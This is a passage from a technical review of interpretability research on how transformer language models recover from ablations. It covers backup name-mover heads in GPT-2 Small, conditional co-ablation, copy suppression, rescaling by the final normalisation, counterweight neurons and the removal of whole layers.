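A third component, n, also has an output of 1 but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the value of b does not affect the logit. So b and n have the same output, and removing either one or changing it slightly has no effect on the logit. Any score based on these three measurements must be the same for both. Removing the primary set changes q to 0 and the logit to base + b. The backup, b, now restores exactly what was lost, so removing it too lowers the logit by 1, while removing n still has no effect.

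The proof shows that such a failure is possible, but real backups need not be completely dormant. The known backups in GPT-2 Small already contributed 0.57 to the intact margin. The proof also covers only measurements of each component by itself. A researcher could learn more from an intact model by comparing heads or by looking at what they attend to.

### How well the method finds the known backups

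Gong and colleagues took the three primary name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small as given and ranked the other 141 heads by several methods. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a known backup head ranks above another head. Ranking by single ablation scored 0.603, and the best standard importance score for the intact model, which uses gradients to estimate each head's effect, reached 0.665. Measuring effects after removing the primary heads scored only 0.758, because many heads that rank high on that measure were already important before the removal. Conditional co-ablation, which subtracts each head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the removal, scored 0.941, and most of the improvement came from the subtraction.

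The top of the list can be unreliable even when the AUC is 0.941. Only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and about six in the top twenty. Using the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference worked better on these heads, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues still prefer the difference, partly because the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is near zero. The recovered fraction has the same problem when the direct effect is near zero.

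Backup heads can also be identified from the intact model more accurately than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the primary heads gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the indirect object gave 0.96, although this requires knowing what the primary heads do. Both rankings score higher partly because they favour late layers, and all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. Among heads in those layers, they scored 0.78 and 0.79, while conditional co-ablation scored 0.91.

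The labels favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers, which is also the first step in conditional co-ablation. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues made a second list of five dormant heads using only attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. Three of the five were among the known backups. The method scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance. The original result also held when averages, samples or random noise replaced the zeros, with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.97.

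Some of the high-ranking heads outside the list may be real substitutes that nobody had recorded. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the primary heads and holding the top eight at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Holding the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and holding random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The responses of the top eight therefore support the answer. But the test doesn't show that the method picked the best eight, because holding eight heads chosen by the gradient score, none of which were known backups, lowered the margin by 1.36.

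### The method needs the right starting set

Removing any important group of heads might cause the same later heads to matter more. To test this, Gong and colleagues examined 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in the damage they did, how much they changed the output, and their depth. When the method started from these groups, its AUC for finding the backups averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13. When it started from the real name-movers on the same new prompts, the AUC was about 0.94. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general.

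The search works even with an incomplete starting set. Starting with one primary head gave an AUC of 0.94, and starting with two gave 0.97. Unrelated heads in the set lower the AUC more. Adding one to the three primary heads reduced it to 0.92, and adding four reduced it to 0.74.

Conditional co-ablation can't find the starting set by itself, and single ablations are a poor way to look for it, since removing a component with a good substitute has little effect. Measuring direct effects is more promising for heads that write to the answer. The name-movers stand out because they directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, even though removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28. This method doesn't help with earlier components, because their direct effects are close to zero.

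The evidence outside this task is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much each head's response supported recovery in twelve other tests, using three forms of prompt for each of four types of head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve, but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight other language models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on copying a repeated sequence. In each model, they removed four important heads and then ten more chosen by the method. Removing the chosen ten always did more damage than removing ten random heads. But on average across model families, it did no more damage than removing ten chosen by the gradient score that had performed poorly in GPT-2 Small.

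### Rescaling one head to replace another

A component might be able to do another's work without ever doing so in an ordinary run. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, test for this by removing one attention head and rescaling another in the same layer. For each input, they look for the scaling factor that brings the model's output closest to the original. They call the result conditional functional substitutability:

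substitutability = 1 − (remaining damage after the best rescaling / damage from deletion alone)

Chen and colleagues measure damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If deleting a head causes a divergence of 0.010 and rescaling another head reduces it to 0.006, the score is 0.4 (the numbers are invented). A score of 1 means the other head fully replaced the missing one, and a score near 0 means no amount of rescaling helped much. They leave out cases where deletion has almost no effect, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

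They applied this to four Qwen2.5 language models, at three depths in each. For every head they took the score of its best substitute in the layer, and then averaged these scores over heads and texts. A head with a good substitute was more common in the larger models:

| Model | Best substitute in the layer | Best of two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.32 | 0.20 |
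| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The best score tends to rise when there are more heads to choose from, even if the typical substitute is no better. The last column controls for this by allowing only two candidates per head. The scores are lower but still rise with model size, so the larger Qwen models have better substitutes as well as more of them. This doesn't hold among four image models, where the best score rose steadily from 0.34 to 0.60 but the two-candidate score fell before it rose again.

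The score also depends on the number of heads in each layer. Chen and colleagues trained three small language models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of heads per layer. The average best score was 0.20 with 6 heads, 0.21 with 12 and 0.26 with 24. Comparing scores between models with different numbers of heads is therefore risky.

Chen and colleagues found that similarity between heads barely predicted which ones could substitute for each other in an image model. For several heads in every layer, they ranked five possible substitutes by how closely they matched the head in their weights, where they attended and what they added to the residual stream. None of these rankings had a correlation above 0.02 with the ranking by substitutability, while a gradient-based measure of importance reached 0.24. They didn't repeat this comparison in the Qwen models, so we don't know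 whether similarity is as uninformative there.

The best substitute also changed from one input to another. In the same image model, a typical head's most common best substitute was the best for only 31% of the 32 images, barely more than the 29% or so expected if the best of the five were random for each image. But the variation wasn't just noise, because slightly changing the colour left the best substitute the same in 83% of cases. A fixed list pairing each head with one backup would therefore describe this model badly.

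A head that can replace either of two others may be unable to replace both at once, so testing heads in pairs doesn't necessarily show which larger groups can be removed. Chen and colleagues therefore tried every way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 heads in the last layer of an image model. Keeping the best three for each image gave 81.5% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. But they found these heads by checking the output for every combination, and the model has no such procedure for choosing them, so the result is an upper limit on what the layer could lose.

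### Possible substitutes and unaided recovery

Rescaling shows what another head could do if an experimenter increased its output, but the head may not increase its output unaided in an ordinary forward pass after an ablation. Heads in the same layer can't respond to one another because they run in parallel on the same residual stream, so removing one leaves the outputs of the others unchanged. Any self-repair must come from later in the network, while Chen and colleagues tested only substitutes from the same layer.

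High substitutability therefore doesn't predict high self-repair. A head could have a perfect substitute in the same layer, with a score of 1, and the model could still lose the head's entire contribution. Later layers could also restore all of a head's contribution even if no head in the same layer could replace it. To learn how a model behaves after damage, a researcher needs joint ablations or measurements of recovery rather than rescaling.

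Conditional co-ablation comes closer to measuring unaided recovery because it never adjusts the candidate head. But a high score shows only that a head matters more when the primary heads are ablated, not whether the ablation activated it or it was already active. Some backup heads are in layer 9, the same layer as the earliest primary heads, so their output can't have changed in response to the ablation.

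The measure of substitutability compares heads only within a layer, which also limits what it can show about depth. Chen and colleagues enlarged a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer in two ways. Adding six heads to each layer raised the average best score from 0.21 to 0.25, while adding six layers left it almost unchanged. They suggest that extra layers may provide more independent functions. But adding layers doesn't give any head more neighbours in its own layer, and the measure would miss any substitution between layers.

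### Joint ablation in sorting models

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested joint ablation in ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads. Ye trained them to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Some components, mostly heads in the second layer, had large gradients but made little difference when removed. Ablating these components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them all together lowered it by 43.8 points.

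Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but this compares it with 3.1 points, the average loss for one component. The prediction should be the sum of the losses. An average of between three and four attention heads per model met Ye's criterion, which would put the sum at about 11 points. The joint loss is then roughly four times as large as predicted, which is still a substantial positive interaction.

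The average also hides large differences between models that differ only in their random starting point. In one model, removing the components one at a time slightly improved accuracy, while removing them together cut it from 73% to zero. In another, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them all lowered it by 14. Since the group had at least two components, the individual losses add up to at least 18 points, which is more than the joint loss, so there was no sign of substitution.

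This result is less conclusive than the one for the name-movers, for two reasons. Ye chose components whose individual removal had little effect, so the losses from single removals were bound to be small. Ye also counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was in order. As in the example with a lead of 3, the components could have added independently to the logit margin for each number, with accuracy collapsing only once several were removed. Measuring that margin as well as accuracy would help to distinguish this from real substitution.

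### Groups of induction heads

Larger models show a similar effect for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of GPT-2 Small to estimate which heads can pass information to which others, then used an algorithm to divide the heads into strongly connected groups. One group of 30 contained all five of the strongest induction heads.

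To measure copying, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Nothing in the first block is predictable, but the model can predict the second by copying. The difference in average prediction error between the two blocks shows how well it does so. Wang used mean ablation and recorded how much of this difference each ablation destroyed:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 Small | Copying ability destroyed |
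|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| 1 previous-token head | 1.9% |
| 24 other heads in the group | 13.5% |
| The previous-token head and the 24 others | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Removing random groups of 30 heads from the same layers typically destroyed about 2%, so the number of heads removed doesn't by itself explain the large effect.

The clearest evidence of substitution is among the heads other than the five induction heads. Removing the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9%, and removing the 24 others without it destroyed 13.5%, but removing them all together destroyed 72.9%, an interaction of +57.5 percentage points. Previous-token heads supply information that induction heads need for copying. One explanation is that some of the 24 can supply it when the main previous-token head is missing, although the experiment doesn't identify which ones.

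Wang presents the whole group as another example of damage greater than the sum of its parts. The joint loss of 94.7% does exceed the 76.2% total from removing the five induction heads, the previous-token head and the 24 others separately. But if we split the group into the five induction heads and the remaining 25, the separate losses add up to 133.7%, giving an interaction of −39 points. This matches the example in which both components are necessary, and it makes sense if the five heads depend on the other 25. The measure also has a ceiling, because a model can't lose much more than all of its copying ability. Two groups will therefore have a negative interaction whenever removing either one destroys well over half of that ability, however the groups are related.

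The same group can thus contain both components that substitute for one another and components that depend on one another. Whether the group's interaction is positive or negative depends on how the researcher divides it, so a single value for a large group is little help in identifying which components can replace each other.

In GPT-2 Medium, removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of copying, but removing the other 42 heads in their group destroyed 75.4%, and removing all 47 destroyed 93.4%. The results were less clear in some of Wang's six models. In GPT-Neo, removing random groups of the same size destroyed between 64% and 97%, so the 101% loss from removing the chosen group proves little. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to locate anything precisely.

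### What this leaves open about whole layers

The strongest evidence for substitutes concerns attention heads. Gong and colleagues scored slices of MLP layers, but only to check that the calculation worked, and they had no known MLP backups to compare the scores with. Chen and colleagues compared heads within a layer, and Wang removed groups of heads spread over many layers. Ye's components included MLP layers, but the joint ablations don't single out one whole layer as a substitute for another. The tasks involve sorting or copying what is already in the prompt, and none requires the model to recall a stored fact, such as which sport Wagner played.

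McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention and MLP layers, but only one at a time, so they didn't measure what happens when the layer that responds to the ablation is also missing. Ablating attention layers 18 and 20 together would show how much the answer depends on layer 20 substituting for layer 18.

Results for individual heads don't automatically carry over to whole layers. In GPT-2 Small, the three primary name-movers are in layers 9 and 10, and the backups are in layers 9 to 11. Removing all of attention layer 9 would therefore remove both primary and backup heads, along with heads that do something else. A model could have many substitutes for individual heads and still perform much worse without one layer, if the substitutes are in that same layer. It could also tolerate the loss of a layer whose heads have no close substitutes, if later layers compute the answer another way.

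Layers have fewer combinations to test than heads do. The 64 attention and MLP layers in the Hydra study form 2,016 pairs, few enough to ablate every one. But a layer does many things at once, so the loss from ablating two together would reflect both substitution and dependence between them. Positive and negative interactions could cancel, as they could in Wang's group of 30 heads, so a total interaction near zero wouldn't show that the two layers work independently.

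## What makes the output recover

A logit can recover after an ablation without any other component replacing what the ablated one contributed. In Pythia-1B, for example, part of the last-layer heads' contribution returns after they are ablated, although there is no later head or MLP layer to restore it. In other cases, a later component writes the answer that the ablated one would have written. The recovered fraction can be the same in both cases, so other evidence is needed to identify the cause.

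### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller. The final normalisation then divides it by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda worked out the effect for a head with no attention or MLP layer after it. Let s be the divisor in the intact run, s′ the divisor after the ablation, and D the head's direct effect:

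change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · original logit + (s/s′) · D

The part with the original logit is the gain from amplifying what was already there. The other part is the loss of the head's contribution, which the smaller divisor also amplifies.

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the ablation directly removes 0.5 of it, and s/s′ is 1.02. Amplification raises the remaining 14.5 to 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. That is a recovery of 0.29, or 58% of the direct loss, although no component has changed its output. A 2% change in scale has this much effect because it acts on the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's share of it.

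The stream shrinks because the outputs of different components often point partly in the same direction. When a head strongly supports the right token, other components probably do too. Subtracting the head's output therefore shortens the total, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this on one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

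Zero ablation can even raise the right answer's logit. For another last-layer head in the same model, it shortened the residual stream by about 5%, and the logit rose on some tokens even though the head had been contributing positively to it. In the formula, with s/s′ at 1.05 and the other numbers as before, amplification adds 0.75 and the direct loss is about 0.53, so the logit rises by about 0.22. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would wrongly conclude that the head had been lowering the logit. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, zero ablation changed the scale about as much as the other two replacements did.

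Rescaling multiplies every logit by practically the same factor, so it can widen or narrow the gap between two tokens' logits but, unlike the other mechanisms, can't change which is higher. If an ablation drops the right answer below another token, normalisation won't put it back on top. This kind of recovery shows up in logits, margins and probabilities, but not in a test that only counts right answers.

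Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30%, but their summary of findings describes this as a share of the self-repair, while their analysis describes it as a share of the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Normalisation would then account for 0.15 of that if the figure is a share of the direct effect, but only 0.09 if it is a share of the self-repair. The calculation they describe divides by the direct effect, so that reading is safer. The average is also ambiguous because they capped each token's value, and they treat it as a sign that the effect is substantial rather than as a measurement.

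Researchers can remove this source of recovery by holding the normalisation divisor at its value from the intact model during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads stood out more clearly from the other heads, so rescaling can't explain why they differ from the rest.

### Suppression that lifts

Some later components lower the score of whichever answer is currently ahead. When an ablation removes part of that answer's support, they lower it less, and the logit falls by less than expected. McGrath and colleagues compare this with replacement in a toy model. An input u sets the output x of an early component, so x = u in the intact run. A later component adds a response f, and the result is

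y = x + f(x, u)

An ablation sets x to 0. They then ask which responses would leave y unchanged, and give two:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Rushing and Nanda describe a milder form of erasure in which the later component cancels only 70% of what the earlier one wrote. The table shows all three cases with u = 1.

| Later response | y before ablation | y after ablation | Direct effect | Total effect | Recovered fraction |
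|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases everything (f = −x) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| Erases 70% (f = −0.7x) | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 | −0.3 | 70% |
| Replaces what is missing | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 | 0 | 100% |

Full erasure and full replacement both give a recovered fraction of 100%. Under replacement, a second component supplies the answer after the ablation, whereas under erasure the ablated component's contribution was never in the output. Partial erasure gives a recovered fraction of 70% because the intact model was using only 30% of the component's contribution, even though none of that contribution remains after the ablation.

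Erasure in this sense requires the earlier component to cause the later one's response. If a third component drove both, their outputs could cancel in the intact run, but removing one wouldn't change the other.

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in their model, in proportions that changed with depth. When they ablated an early layer, changes in later attention layers made up much more of the response. By layer 22, changes in the MLP layers predicted the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less. The study's most regular result, the nearly straight line relating loss to compensation at layer 23, therefore comes mainly from reduced suppression, although the name Hydra suggests new heads taking over. A component that always cancels a fixed share of what it receives would produce such a line.

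Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, then picked out the neuron that compensated most on the tokens where that layer compensated most. On many tokens, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, which they call anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole was usually raising the same logit, so a measurement of the whole layer would have missed the suppression inside it.

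A few neurons often produce much of the recovery. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so anti-erasure is only part of what the layer does. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked compensator typically had a negative effect on the answer in the intact run, so the strongest compensators are not always suppressors.

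Attention heads can suppress an answer too, and researchers understand one of them unusually well. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components tend to predict "love", which is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression.

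Much of their evidence comes from the weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything it does except suppressing tokens that the model is already predicting and that appear earlier in the text. The remaining behaviour preserved 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, averaged over ordinary web text.

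In the indirect-object task, the name-mover heads raise the logit of "Mary". In response to that prediction, this head and a similar one in layer 11 attend to the earlier "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the name-movers, the two heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less, but neither takes over finding or copying the name. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name-movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to the margin changed. These two heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

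Removing a suppressing head can also trigger recovery. If the head in layer 10 doesn't suppress a copied word, the word is still a strong prediction at layer 11, so a similar head there takes over the missing work by lowering the word's score more than it otherwise would. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of the first head's indirect effect on prediction error to its effect on the later head.

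### Components that write the answer themselves

The clearest cases of replacement are attention layer 20 in the Hydra study and the backup name-movers in GPT-2 Small. The backups already contributed positively to the margin in the intact model, so when their contribution rose after the primary heads were removed, it can't have been because the backups were suppressing the answer less.

McDougall and colleagues found that the name-movers affect backup heads and suppressing heads in opposite ways:

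| Type of head | When the name-movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name-movers therefore raises the margin through both types of head, because the suppressing heads attend less to "Mary" and lower the margin less, while the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise it more.

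The two types also seem to respond to different parts of what the name-movers write. Copy suppression depends partly on the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the name-mover output that later heads receive, most backup heads' contributions hardly changed. Something else in that output must limit their contributions. It could be a sign that the copying has already happened, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

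Of the mechanisms so far, only replacement produces the missing contribution again. "Mary" is still in the prompt, and the backup head reads the name from the same place as the head it replaces. A rise in layer 20's contribution doesn't show whether the layer likewise draws on information about Wagner that earlier layers had already brought together or adds knowledge from its own weights.

### Recruited or always active

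Researchers, including Gong and colleagues, often describe a backup as dormant until an ablation activates it. Ahmad and colleagues reject this description. They argue that compensating components already respond to the ablated one in the intact model, and that the ablation only changes the input to a fixed rule. An ordinary ablation can't settle this because it compares a component's behaviour only with its input intact and with its input gone, and either a switch or a gradual response could produce both results.

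Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) whether factual statements from matched true and false pairs were true or false. In each model, they found that one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the other statement in the pair removed 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

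They then moved the core along their scale for replacement values, which they call the dose axis, from its own activation (a dose λ of +1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to its partner's value (−1):

core activation = midpoint − (λ/2) · (partner's value − own value)

At each dose, they measured the contribution of later "directions", meaning single neurons or similarly small parts of a head or MLP layer, each of which adds a fixed vector to the stream in varying amounts. To do this, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, taken from a run with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution E supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between +1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

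E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and the slope γ measures how the direction's contribution depends on the core. A direction with a negative slope works against the core, and they call it a counterweight. If the slope is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal.

One late neuron in Qwen has an own value of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. According to the line, it lowers the margin by 2.95 in the intact model, by 1.79 when the core is neutral, and by 0.63 when the core has its partner's value. If an ordinary ablation left the core neutral, the neuron would appear to restore 1.16 of the margin, although it never supports the right verdict in this range.

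Other counterweights change sign. A neuron in Llama goes from about −0.05 to +0.02 over the same range. Below zero, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a neuron that keeps working against the core ends up helping the right one, which can look like recruitment. Ahmad and colleagues' choice of intervention matters because, if the line holds, a replacement value that ignores whether the statement is true can remove a counterweight's opposition but can't reverse the signal the counterweight responds to.

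Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. Ahmad and colleagues count these 68 as following the law, although a direction can pass this test without fitting a line closely. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

The evidence for the shape comes from the doses +½ and −½, which were measured after the lines were fixed. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model, but joining the nearest measured points predicted the responses better, and so did a slightly curved line. The average response is therefore smooth and close to straight, but the test doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth shapes. Because the test averages over several hundred pairs of statements, the result could also look gradual even if a neuron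 switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

They repeated the experiment with the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, taking two name-movers in layer 9 as the core and swapping the names between prompts. Seven of the ten heads they tested in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, the suppressing head in layer 11, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled the suppressing head in layer 10. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that one of these heads makes up for the other.

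One of the seven is the third primary name-mover, in layer 10. Like the backups, it contributes more when the two primary name-movers in layer 9 contribute less, so the division into primary and backup heads depends partly on which heads a researcher removes first.

### How far the two accounts really differ

A component with a negative slope can oppose the answer, support it or contribute nothing in the intact model, because its contribution there is own + γ. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes nothing at a dose of +1, 0.5 at a dose of ½, and 1 when the core is neutral. It is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but most people would also call it a dormant backup.

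The artificial model that Gong and colleagues use to define a perfectly dormant backup has this property. The backup contributes (1 − q) · b to the logit, where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. If q could fall gradually instead of switching, the contribution would rise linearly. A smooth response is therefore evidence against an abrupt switch, but it can't show whether the backup was contributing anything before the ablation.

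Settling that requires measuring the component's contribution in the intact model. The Qwen neuron was opposing the verdict, so it responds to the ablation by suppressing the verdict less. The known backup heads in GPT-2 Small were already helping a little, so they were neither fully dormant nor suppressors. Rushing and Nanda add that these heads also copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. "Always active" therefore describes them better than "dormant", although they contribute more after an ablation. Calling all such components counterweights would group these backups with the copy-suppression head, which helps the output recover only by suppressing less.

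Ahmad and colleagues also found that the weights partly predict the size of the slope. A later direction tends to have a larger slope when the weights through which it reads the stream more closely match the vector written by the core, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. In GPT-2 Small, the match was informative only for the weights that determine what a head looks for, which agrees with the finding that name-movers change where later heads attend. The match shows that the connection exists before any ablation, but a connection to a dormant backup would too, because the weights never change. The match also predicted a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

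Normalisation explains very little of these responses. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how much rescaling could have contributed for one prominent neuron in each of three models. It was at most 0.6% with the core within its natural range, and at most 4.5% with the core pushed far beyond it. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, because deleting a head tends to shrink the stream, while swapping in a partner's value leaves a signal of ordinary size in it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

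Ahmad and colleagues tested only directions that strongly raise or lower words related to truth and falsity, so the count of 68 and the ratio of 52 to 16 describe this selection, not the model as a whole. The test would have missed a compensating component that passes on information in some other form. The results for the four large models come from one task, read at a single token. A straight line also stops describing the responses outside the natural range of activations, where most of them level off. Zero ablation, and sometimes mean ablation, can push a component outside that range.

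Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out that a component with no measurable link to the core in the intact model could switch on after an ablation. For most of the components tested, the evidence so far favours gradual responses built on connections already active in the intact model. It doesn't show that replacement is only the lifting of suppression.

### Why training might produce recovery

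A language model in normal use never loses a layer, so using parameters to withstand that loss seems wasteful. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads in 2022, suggested that dropout was responsible. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. But the Hydra model recovered strongly even though it was trained without dropout or random skipping of layers. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore unnecessary for either effect. It could still strengthen them, which researchers could test by comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

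McGrath and colleagues propose that something similar to dropout might happen by accident during training. If weight updates occasionally break a component, networks that can cope with the failure would have an advantage, even if the finished model never needed the ability. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. Another possible explanation they mention is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap.

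Both of these dropout explanations assume that robustness is useful at some point in training. Suppression doesn't require that assumption, because a suppressing component can be useful in every ordinary run. McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons such heads might form. They might reduce overconfidence, since raising the score of an already likely word lowers the loss only slightly when the prediction is right but raises it a lot when the prediction is wrong. They might correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. Or they might correct for using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes a model overrate the current word as a prediction for the next one.

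The overconfidence explanation has some support, because removing the direct effect of the copy-suppression head was enough to turn GPT-2 Small from overconfident on balance to underconfident. But that could be a side effect of correcting bad copying. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing heads also appear in models without one. On any of these accounts, recovery is a by-product, because a head that suppresses a strong prediction will suppress it less when an experimenter has weakened that prediction.

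Replacement is harder to explain this way, and Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token, and many layers act to reduce its error. Several heads can then make the same correction, and the earliest one that responds to the error makes it and leaves a signal that it has been made. If an experimenter removes that head, the error remains, and a later head corrects it. The same process could also produce suppression, since reducing the error sometimes means lowering a guess that is too strong.

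Two of their experiments support this. In the first, they gave the backup name-movers the residual stream that the primary name-movers normally receive, and the backups began copying names, so both types of head respond to the same cue. In the second, they added a head's output to that head's own input. Some heads then contributed less to the answer, in proportion to the amount added, as if the work were already done. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two, so only part of the model behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

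Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the hypothesis, citing the apparent lack of self-repair for previous-token and induction heads, and tasks that depend on chains of specialised heads that can't easily be repeated in later layers. They suggest that some jobs may be too basic, or too complex, for several heads to share. The hypothesis does not cover the rescaling by normalisation, because that follows from the arithmetic of the final step and needs no explanation in terms of what training rewards.

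Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the four models as they were before instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The main counterweights responded there too. Those in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral restored between 11% and 27% of the margin lost, compared with 6% to 11% after tuning, although the untuned models' original margins were much smaller. These responses must therefore develop before instruction tuning, while the model learns to predict text. To find out why they develop, McDougall and colleagues propose examining copies of a model saved during training, to see whether suppressing heads appear at the same time as the heads whose copying they restrain.

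## Removing whole layers, and how the result depends on the test

The substitutes identified so far are mostly single heads or neurons, but researchers have also removed whole layers, sometimes dozens at once. The results are evidence about how many of its layers a model needs.

To skip a layer, a researcher feeds its input straight into the next layer, so that neither its attention layer nor its MLP layer adds anything to the residual stream. A layer's removability is how little the model loses when this happens. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, write the damage from removing a set of layers S as

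Δ(S) = loss of the model without S − loss of the intact model

A small Δ means that the layers are easy to remove. For tests with right and wrong answers, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, use accuracy above chance instead:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the intact model − chance)

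On a test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. A layer whose removal cuts accuracy from 75% to 50% has a relevance of 0.5, and one whose removal cuts it to 25% has a relevance of 1. Relevance is negative if the model does better without the layer.

### Why a small loss is ambiguous

A layer can be removable because it adds little to the answer or because other parts of the model compensate for its removal. In an invented example, skipping either of two layers lowers the logit margin by 0.1. One layer contributed only 0.1, while the other contributed 1.5, of which later layers restored 1.4 when it was skipped. Researchers need other measurements to tell these cases apart. If the test records only accuracy, a layer can also look removable because skipping it shrinks the correct answer's margin but leaves that answer ranked first.

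| Why the loss is small | Direct effect of the layer | Response of later layers | Loss after removing a suspected substitute too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer adds little | Small | Little or none | About the sum of the single losses |
| Later layers cover for it | Large | They restore most of the loss | More than the sum |
| The answer had margin to spare | Large | Little or none | About the sum in margin, perhaps more in accuracy |

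Removing layers together also works for early layers, where direct effects are uninformative. If one layer can be removed because others compensate for it, removing those others should have a larger effect once that layer is gone.

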